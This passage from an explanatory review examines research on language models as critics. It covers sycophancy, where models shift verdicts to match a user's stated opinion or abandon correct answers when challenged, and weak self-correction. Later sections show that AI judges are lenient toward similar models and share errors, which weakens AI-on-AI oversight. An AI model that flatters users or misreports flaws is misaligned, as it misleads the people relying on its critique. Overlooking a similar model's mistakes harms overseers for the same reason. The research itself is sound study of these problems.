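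Agreeing with the user did not make Qwen a better critic. It went from reporting the smell far too often to never reporting it, even in the real cases, and neither answer would have told a programmer much. The biased prompts also told the models which answer to give, so the models may sometimes have changed their answers to follow an instruction rather than to defer to the user's belief. No prompt tested the opposite case, in which a user suspects a smell in clean code.

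### Users who suggest an answer

Tentative suggestions also affect models' answers. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, sometimes adding a student's guess such as "Is it distance decay?" With GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one. The total difference between these two cases was about 30 points for that model and 8 for GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 followed students' suggestions more than GPT-4o did, although both were right 84% of the time without a suggestion.

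Arvin also looked at the probabilities the small model assigned to each answer. On one question it gave 64% to the correct option, B, and 21% to C. When the student asked whether the answer was C, the probability of C rose to 99%.

Because the gains and losses are about equal, a student whose guesses are right half the time would gain nothing overall. A student who is usually right would get more accurate answers from the model, but the improvement would come from her own knowledge. Similarly, a critic that became more accurate by adopting an expert author's doubts would score well on a test of correctness while telling the author nothing new.

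Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, separated the wording of a question from the reasons that come with it. They built 54,756 questions from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The correct category is "courts", and the model might have to answer "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?" On multiple-choice questions, nine open models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question named the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one.

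In Kim and colleagues' tests, a leading question reduced accuracy more than a one-sided reason did. Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time when the question named a wrong answer, and 77% of the time when the question was neutral but came with a reason that favoured a wrong answer. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 61% and 67% of the time, so it was much less sensitive to the wording. If critiques work similarly, "How fair is the comparison, given the settings table?" is a safer request than "Is my baseline too weak?" The tests covered only short answers without written reasoning, and included no closed models on these tasks.

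### What newer models do

Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran an early test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked models to comment on texts, and the comments were more favourable when the user claimed to like the text and less favourable when the user claimed to dislike it. Arvin notes that GPT-4, the most capable model in that study, was the least sycophantic. The models tested are now several generations old.

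Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model first judged whether the action in a short moral story was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed the conversation with and without a line in which the user pushed back. The difference between the two replays shows how much that line changed the answer, beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency.

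| Model | Change when the user states the opposite opinion | Change when the user only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Claude Opus 5's responses did not change. Across the models, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion was almost unrelated to the tendency to give in to a challenge, so a single sycophancy score can't show how a model will treat a particular user. An author who writes "I think the statistics are fine" may need to worry about different models than one who writes "Are you sure about the statistics?"

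A stated opinion also moved the verdict about 40 points more when the model's own repeated answers to a story had been divided than when all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the shift on its ten most divided stories was 92 points. Authors tend to ask for a second opinion on unclear cases, where a model is most likely to repeat the opinion they already hold.

The stories have no agreed answer, so a changed verdict is neither right nor wrong. Huang and Zhang therefore repeated the test on arithmetic problems. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without a challenge. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated answers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting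 only changed answers would make the two models look equally sycophantic, even though challenging Sonnet got the user a real check. Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before the answer, so the results may overstate how often they change their answers when challenged if they are allowed to reason for longer.

### Limitations that authors disclose

Writers may state doubts in a draft even if they state none in the prompt. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 500 papers that were reviewed at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and that stated their own limitations. They compared those limitations, point by point, with the human reviews and with reviews by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's reviews matched the stated limitations 4.5 times as much as the human reviews did. Reviews by three open models also matched them more than the human reviews did.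 All four models are now old, so the ratio may have changed.

This doesn't have to mean the models were copying, since authors often know what is wrong with their work and any careful critic might raise the same problems. One paper in the set, NEFTune, introduced a way of improving chatbots by adding noise during training. It conceded that the evaluation relied mainly on one benchmark, that the method had not been fully tested on larger models, that most runs used fixed settings and that it was not known exactly why the method worked. GPT-4o's review listed the same four weaknesses, and all four are real. But its point about larger models began "Paper admits", which suggests that it came from the paper's own statement rather than from examining the experiments.

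Human reviewers may also account for part of the ratio if they don't bother to repeat what authors have conceded, as Xu and colleagues suggest. If a reviewer noticed all four of NEFTune's limitations but left them out, GPT-4o would seem to copy more than it did.

To separate copying from independent detection, an experiment would need three versions of each paper: the original, one without its limitations section, and one with a plausible but false limitation added. If a critic still raises the real limitations when the section is missing, it must be finding them in the rest of the paper, and if it repeats the false one, it is copying. Ye and colleagues compared models with people on papers that still had their limitations sections, so their figure can't show whether the models copied. The security experiments show that a remark can change a model's verdict on identical code, which makes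 some copying likely.

The answer matters for judging the critic's ability, but it matters less to the author, who gains little when a critique repeats a limitation she has already printed. The repetition may also displace something more useful. Ye and colleagues warn that authors could steer reviews by admitting only weaknesses they can easily fix. An honest author could do the same by accident. If her limitations paragraph lists three minor problems, the critique may spend most of its length on them and not mention the customers who appear in both sets of data.

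### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied how a chatbot's agreement affects its user. They recruited 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning and gave each one two programs to fix, with four planted errors in each program. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions, which another model with access to the solutions had inferred from the conversation. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to agree with the student, while the corrective one had no special instructions and mostly pointed out the mistakes.

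Before using each chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong and rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. They rated the same statements again afterwards. This method is less complete than asking authors to list every doubt in advance, but it lets the researchers compare a chatbot's effect with what each student already believed.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not reliably different from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, received code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several more messages trying to get that code to run.

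The corrective chatbot weakened students' wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one left them about the same. Neither significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct. In this experiment, the sycophantic chatbot did harm mainly by failing to correct students, and there is little sign that its agreement made them more certain. That differs from the double counting that Amin and colleagues model, in which people treat their own view repeated back to them as new evidence, although 24 students are too few to rule out double counting.

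Only seven students described a difference related to agreement. Five noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and twelve noticed no difference. The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. One student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a critique has challenged them.

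The gap probably overstates what an ordinary chatbot would do, because the list of misconceptions gave the corrective chatbot an advantage. In early trials, the two chatbots behaved alike when students simply asked what was wrong with the code, since such questions reveal little about what the student believes. The difference appeared only after Bo and colleagues encouraged students to bring their own hypotheses.

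### How often people reveal what they think

Sycophancy would matter less in practice if most people asked open questions. Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, looked for biasing phrases in 35,784 prompts that developers had sent to ChatGPT. They narrowed these to 5,269 prompts about coding and found an explicit cue in 97, or 1.84%. The most common type was a request for agreement, such as "Am I right?", with 30 cases. Another 25 used loaded wording, and 12 expressed unwarranted certainty.

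Sovrano and colleagues call this a lower bound, because they checked by hand only the prompts their software had picked out and excluded ambiguous phrases. Their definition of a biasing cue is also too narrow to cover every stated doubt. A programmer who writes that the bug is probably in the date conversion has told the model what she suspects, but her wording might not count as a biasing cue because it is neutral.

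People probably reveal more about what they suspect is wrong when they ask for criticism than when they ask for code. Someone who asks for help with an essay often mentions the part that worries her, and many scientific papers contain a limitations section. The 1.84% figure shows that blatant cues are rare in ordinary programming prompts, but it is a poor estimate of how often authors reveal their suspicions to a critic.

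### The cost of suppressing agreement

Telling a critic about a doubt can also be the best way to use the critic. If the student mentions that her baseline may be weak, the model may check the settings table first and find evidence that confirms this. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recalculations are a simple example, because the user's challenge led the model to do work it would otherwise have skipped.

A model that had learned to ignore its users would lose this benefit. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a user's wrong answer with how often they accept a user's correct answer after making a mistake. Models that did one more often also tended to do the other more often, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. Prompts that warn against sycophancy face the same trade-off, as does steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly.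 A model may therefore score low on sycophancy only because it rarely changes its answer, even when the user is right.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar conflict between resisting unsupported pressure and responding to real evidence. Several methods, applied during or after training, often improved one while worsening the other. The two behaviours appear to depend on overlapping parts of the network, and a first attempt to separate them produced only modest gains that varied by model.

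More selective methods have the model give evidence before a verdict. In the code-smell study, Fahad and colleagues tried a prompt that presented the user's opinion as an unverified claim and told the model to list structural signs of the smell first. Flip rates fell to between 12% and 46%. Qwen found 56% of the classes that do too many jobs, up from at most 6% under the biased prompts. Because the prompt changed two things at once, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from listing the signs first. Sovrano and colleagues found that a warning to avoid cognitive bias, alone, made no significant difference to any of the eight biases they tested. When the model also stated the relevant engineering principles before answering, its sensitivity to biased wording fell by about half.

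Asking a critic for evidence is of limited use if it has no way to obtain any. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) examines models that see scripted answers from other participants instead of a user's opinion. Across six methods and three datasets, greater resistance to wrong answers came with less openness to right ones. Models conformed most on questions they had no independent way to check. This is a reason for the student who doubts her baseline to give the critic her code and let it rerun the older program with better settings, since another instruction to be honest would not give it anything to check.

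## Experiments on models correcting their own answers

Programmers often have a model write a function, then ask it in the same conversation whether the function has any bugs. Students do this with essays, and researchers with passages of a paper. They are asking for self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information. Users who didn't write the text themselves have few prior doubts about it, so almost any correct point will be new to them. The harder questions are whether the model's points are correct, and whether the text is sound when the model finds no problems.

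Most experiments on self-correction give a model problems with known answers, usually in mathematics, and check its answers before and after it reviews them. The experiments below measure how well a model criticises its own work, and a model that can't find its own mistakes can't tell the user about them. None of these experiments recorded what a user suspected beforehand.

### Early gains and a leaked answer key

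*Self-Refine* (2023) reported large improvements when a model criticised its own answer and then rewrote it. On one task, writing text that includes a given set of words, the score rose from 44 to 67. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the request for a review had explained the task more fully than the request for the first draft. With the fuller instructions in the first request, the first draft scored 81.8, and the review then lowered the score to 75.1.

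Other reported gains depended on an answer key. In two more systems, the researchers' program compared each answer with the correct one and let the model try again only if it was wrong, so a retry could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 five-option questions right, and on each retry it picks at random from the options it hasn't tried. It would reach 82 on average after one round and 88 after two, without detecting any mistakes itself.

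GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% under this rule on CommonSenseQA, a test with five options per question. Huang and colleagues then took away the answer key, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. Its score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review and was 41.8% after two. The researchers suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them. GPT-4 lost only two points on the same test, but it dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics.

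Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and found the same two problems in several prominent studies. They concluded that no study had shown that models can successfully correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks whose answers the model can easily check piece by piece, such as listing politicians born in New York. Models could usually revise well when they received reliable feedback, but they couldn't generate that feedback themselves.

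Ordinary users can also make the Self-Refine mistake of crediting a review with an improvement that came from adding a requirement. Someone who asks for an essay, and then asks whether it deals with the main counterargument, will probably get a better essay. But she already knew the essay should deal with the counterargument and left that out of her first request, so the review told her nothing new.

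### The same mistake in two messages

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same mistake either in the model's own message, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. Tsui counted how often the model reached the right final answer, averaged here over 14 open models not trained in long reasoning.

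| Problems | Mistake in the model's message | The same, followed by "Wait" | Mistake in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics, with mistakes from real model output | 20% | 50% | 62% |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on mistakes in its own message to its success rate on mistakes in the user's. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 1.9% of the grade-school mistakes in its own message and 65.2% of those in the user's, so its blind spot was 97%. The average over all models and problems was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the necessary knowledge.

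Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Standard collections of example conversations contain almost no passages in which a writer stops and corrects a mistake. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples with such passages cut its blind spot by 76%.

These figures come from inserted mistakes, many of which the models would never have made. When Tsui took mistakes that small models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to correct the rest, whether the mistakes were presented as the user's or as their own. The size of the blind spot is also in dispute. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' reasoning and found robust self-correction across a range of open models, including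 some without training in long reasoning.

### Reviewing in a new conversation

Tsui's results suggest pasting a draft into a new conversation, where the model receives it as the user's text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces the model had written (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors.

| Review | Planted errors found | Points that matched a planted error |
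|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Twice, in the original conversation | 23% | 21% |
| New conversation, draft only | 27% | 32% |
| New conversation, draft and original request | 22% | 27% |

On a score that combines both columns, a review in a new conversation containing only the draft clearly beat a second review in the original conversation, but did not clearly beat a single review there. Every method missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Some of the unmatched points may have been real flaws that nobody had planted, rather than false alarms.

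The first version of Song's paper reported that the new conversation beat every alternative. A later audit found that one set of records might not be the model's unedited output, and without it the broader advantage was no longer statistically significant. The remaining result is harder to interpret because the model reviewed the Korean drafts in Korean in the original conversation but in English in the new one. A user who wants a second review has some reason to start a new conversation for it, but little reason to expect it to reveal many more problems. A new conversation removes the earlier discussion but not anything false the model learned in training.

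### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct results. In Tsui's test, such models had little or no blind spot. One 70-billion-parameter model recovered from 92% of mistakes in grade-school problems when they were in its own message and 89% when they were in the user's.

That ability has less effect once a model has reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the checks that models made after first reaching an answer kept the same answer or gave another correct one, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra checking took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

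The 2% figure understates how well the checks work, because many of the first answers were already right. Kang and colleagues also count only what happens after the first complete answer, so they leave out slips that a model catches halfway through a calculation. Tsui's test would count those as successes. But a user who asks for a check of a finished draft needs the model to find errors after the answer is complete, and the gains there were small.

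According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five fixes concerned formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, fixed none and made three correct answers wrong. Most of the checking repeated the earlier reasoning. Prompting for richer reflection, such as finding the cause of a failure, could make some of the failed corrections succeed.

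Models appear to correct themselves better when they are trained to do so. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to judge proofs, then rewarded a proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. It also added a check on the judge, which sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. The resulting model performed strongly on competition mathematics, so the earlier failures don't establish a permanent limit on self-correction.

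### When the critique is wrong

Reviewing an answer can also make it worse. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) asked models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to review and revise their answers, with Gemini's extended reasoning switched off. When a model changed its answer, the new one was wrong between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Nearly all the answers they changed had already been wrong, so few of these changes made a correct answer wrong. In a related experiment, three copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition problems. Although 84% of their changed answers were wrong, accuracy rose from 37% to 45%.

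Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after each critique. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Flash-Lite itself and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, each reviewed all 100 solutions without knowing the answers, and accepted or rejected each one. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite revised it once. The last two rows below are calculated from the counts.

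| | Flash-Lite reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Right answers at the end | 58 | 64 |
| Chance of an error after a rejection | 69% | 96% |
| Chance of an error after an acceptance | 17% | 29% |

Flash-Lite caught more of its own errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but its rejections were less informative because it also rejected a third of its correct answers. By the earlier measure of a critic's value, Flash-Lite's verdicts supplied about 0.20 bits per problem, compared with about 0.31 for gpt-oss-20b. Only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two reviewers. An even weaker reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected two solutions and changed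 no answers.

Flash-Lite ignored 15 of its 18 false alarms and returned the same correct answer. In the other three cases it followed the critique and changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Tanveer calculates that following all 18 would have left fewer right answers than having no review. One of the three critiques it followed cited a real theorem about circles to argue that a count of 17 was too high, and Flash-Lite changed its correct 17 to 7. That critique was specific and mathematically fluent, and a trusting author could easily accept one like it.

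The experiment was small. The reviewers received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because longer inputs had exceeded a provider's limit on text per minute and cut off some of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. Flash-Lite may have raised some of its false alarms because the earlier steps were missing.

Criticism from a user can have the same effect. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) challenged, queried or supported models' answers to science questions without revealing which answers were right. On biology questions, the large model Qwen3-max abandoned enough correct answers that its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. The team also trained two smaller models with separate rewards for fixing a wrong answer and for keeping a right one, and a heavy penalty for abandoning a right one. The larger model's average accuracy after criticism rose from 45.4% to 55.6%. Rewarding only the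 final answer achieved little, because it treats keeping a right answer the same as fixing a wrong one.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

A single accuracy figure combines the abilities to notice an error, locate it, and repair it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two separately. Mathematicians marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs, and other models then judged the same proofs. Of the invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 (a predecessor of the GPT-6 models) rejected 73% at its highest reasoning setting but gave a sound reason and location for only 55%. About a quarter of its correct rejections would therefore have misled the proof's author about what was wrong or where.

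GPT-5.5 also rejected 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.8 was more lenient, accepting 96% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 38% of the invalid ones. If half of an author's proofs were invalid, a proof that Opus 4.8 accepted would still have a 39% chance of being invalid, compared with 25% for one that GPT-5.5 accepted.

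Skill at writing proofs only partly predicted skill at checking them. On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs, but also more valid ones. A much smaller model, trained on the mathematicians' notes, did better than GPT-5.5 at deciding which proofs were valid. It checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if it found the proof valid every time. On 94 proofs outside its training data, it rejected 85% of the invalid ones and accepted 79% of the valid ones.

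Image-generation systems can fail to repair an error even when it has been correctly identified. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a critic model inspects a generated picture and sends instructions to an editing model. An untrained critic named the right error and the right object in 39% of faulty pictures from one generator. When the researchers replaced the critic's instructions with correct ones from the benchmark, the editor still failed to repair 61% of that generator's faulty pictures and 68% of another's.

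Someone asking for a critique mainly needs the model to locate the flaw and give a reason she can check. Knowing only that a flaw exists is of little use, since almost every draft has one. She can often fix the flaw herself. Once the doctoral student with the fraud-detection paper knows that the same customers appear in both parts of her data, she doesn't need a model to divide it again.

Self-correction scores can therefore understate how much a critique would help a capable author. Flash-Lite repaired only nine of its wrong answers but flagged 41, and a mathematician who investigated every flag might have fixed many more. The number would depend on how often the critiques named the real flaw, which Tanveer did not grade. The mathematician would also have spent time on 18 false alarms. People who asked a model to write something because they couldn't write it themselves are the least able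 to tell real flaws from false ones.

### What tests, searches and proof checkers add

Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that self-correction works when a reliable outside source supplies the feedback. If a model misreads a request and writes a function that treats Saturday as a working day, the same misreading can make the code look correct on review. But running the function on a Saturday still produces a wrong result. A search can also find a fact missing from both the draft and the model's training data.

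Song's own paper contained a good example. One session of the model drafted the paper, and another reviewed it and found 15 errors. A later session that focused on the references found that seven of the paper's 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. An invented co-author looks like any other name, so rereading the list doesn't reveal the mistake, but looking up the cited paper does.

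Unlike a search engine, which adds facts about the world, a proof checker only tests each step mechanically, so it rejects invalid proofs however fluent they are. This would help models that missed over a quarter of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, provided that somebody first translates the proof into the checker's formal language.

Kamoi and colleagues caution that some studies let a model search the web when reviewing an answer but not when writing it, so part of the improvement came from information that could have gone into the first draft. A user can make that information available from the start by switching on search before the model begins writing. The results of running a program can't inform its first draft, because the program has to be written before anyone can run it.

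Outside checks also miss some errors. A test run covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and a search may return a page that is wrong. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof whose opening statement differs from the theorem the author meant to prove. The student's program would run without an error message with the same customers in both the training and test data, and its excellent score would look like success.

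## Shared errors and self-preference between AI writers and AI critics

A user who doubts that a model can check its own work can give the draft to a different model, but this helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both have learned the same misconception, the critic doesn't flag the writer's mistake (a shared error), and the user is likely to take the lack of criticism as confirmation.

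Researchers measure shared errors by comparing models' verdicts with each other and with an answer key. These comparisons indicate which mistakes a critic could point out, but not which ones the user already suspected.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose a writer and a critic each judge a set of false claims. The writer accepts a share p₁ of them as true, and the critic accepts a share p₂. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would accept a share p₁p₂. The amount by which the real share exceeds p₁p₂ is the covariance of their mistakes. It equals the error correlation ρ (0 for unrelated mistakes, 1 for identical ones) times the standard deviation of each model's mistakes. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens at rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The share of false claims that both models accept is therefore

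p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false-agreement rate" for the share of false claims that two models both accept. This rate is the product of the two models' error rates on false claims, plus the correlation between their errors times the standard deviation of each model's errors. If the writer and the critic each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.3, the first term is 4% and the second is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4.8%, so both models accept 8.8% of false claims. The critic therefore misses 44% of the writer's errors (8.8 of every 20), while a user who knew only the critic's error rate would expect it to miss 20%.

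The next table keeps the writer's error rate at 20% and changes the critic.

| Critic's error rate | Correlation | False claims both accept | Writer's errors the critic misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 5.6% | 28% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 9.7% | 48% |

Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the share of missed errors from 44% to 36%. Halving the critic's error rate instead lowers it to 28%, because that rate appears in both terms of the formula and the correlation appears only in the second. The critic in the last row makes mistakes that are less like the writer's than those of the critic in the second row, but it misses more of the writer's errors because it makes so many more mistakes overall.

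### Critics from a different model family

People who use one model to check another often choose a critic from a different family (a developer's line of models, such as Llama or Qwen). Gorbett and colleagues tested whether this helps, using 15 downloadable models from five families. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews.

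To compare model families, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly lower within families, at 8.4%, than across them, at 8.9%.

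One reason is that two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the first probe's correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims in cross-family pairs, while the chance term p₁p₂ stayed at about 5%. The correlation term makes up half of shared errors, so halving it would cut them by only a quarter, and changing family reduced it by much less than half. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families does little to predict how many errors they share.

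Accuracy also explains why the probes shared fewer errors than the models' written answers did. After the researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, compared with 9.1% according to the first probe. The chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, which accounts for nearly all of that drop.

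The family results may not carry over exactly to critiques, because someone asking for a critique sees only the written answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied written answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to that rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Using a critic from a different family therefore removes some of the overlap but leaves most of it. A difference in family is a reasonable way to choose between equally accurate critics, but a poor reason to choose a less accurate one.

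### Contradictions that reveal a shared error

Measuring shared errors usually requires an answer key, which a user with a new draft doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about each claim separately. A model that agrees both that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72 must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to know which to count the error. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Their rate of shared error is at least the share of pairs in which this happens.

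For example, suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim. The check misses these errors because each model's answers are consistent, and without an answer key they look the same as correct answers.

On written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check found between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It finds the fewest in models that rarely contradict themselves, which people would most like to rely on. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that two models share no errors. The errors it misses can be common. On three of the datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models judged true were false, although the figure was below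 3% on simple facts.

The student with the fraud-detection paper could use the same method. She could ask two models, in separate conversations, whether some customers appear in both the training and the test data, and then whether no customer appears in both. If both models answered "yes" to both questions, she would know that neither had understood how she divided the data. Nobody has tested the method on critiques, and because she has to describe the flaw herself, it would only help her check for one she already suspects.

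### From single claims to whole drafts

In those experiments, other people had chosen the claims. A model that writes a draft chooses its own, and it includes a false one because its training made that claim seem likely. A critic with similar training will tend to rate the same claim as likely, and the draft also surrounds it with supporting argument. Errors may therefore correlate more in drafts than in lists of claims, a possibility that Gorbett and colleagues raise but did not test. The formula also covers only mistakes that appear as claims. The student's paper never states that her customers are properly separated, so a critic has to infer from what the paper leaves out that they are not.

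Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a task closer to reviewing real drafts. They had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They also used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each judge was to the model it marked. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, then divides the remainder by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would predict, and 1 is the maximum.

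AI judges gave higher marks to models that were similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found a significant correlation between similarity and marks for all nine judges (0.35 to 0.65). AI critics therefore tend to be lenient towards writers that make similar mistakes, at least on exam answers, which are much shorter than a paper and seldom depend on a chain of earlier decisions.

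A second problem arises when the critic is less accurate than the writer, because it can mark correct work as wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, because the judge counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Stronger models scored too low, because they lost credit whenever they were right and the judge was wrong. In a critique, these mistakes would be missed errors and false alarms, and a user who gives a strong model's draft to a weaker critic should expect both.

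### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues also tested 71 models on a second set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guesses among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On both sets of questions, more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. Models from different companies can also make nearly all the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

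Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the trend. Accurate models get most of the easy questions right, so a larger share of their apparent errors comes from questions where the official answer is wrong. On those questions, two accurate models would agree on the right answer, and the researchers would count it as a shared mistake. Hard questions with one especially tempting wrong option would have a similar effect, but there the models really would be sharing an error.

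Fewer errors can survive even when the correlation between the models' errors rises. Suppose better training cuts both models' error rates from 20% to 5% while the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of false claims that both accept falls from 8.8% to 3.1%, but the critic now misses 62% of the writer's remaining errors instead of 44%. As models improve, a second model's critique could therefore become less informative even though each model is more reliable. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, and both studies cover models that are now well behind the best available.

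### Nine judges with about two votes

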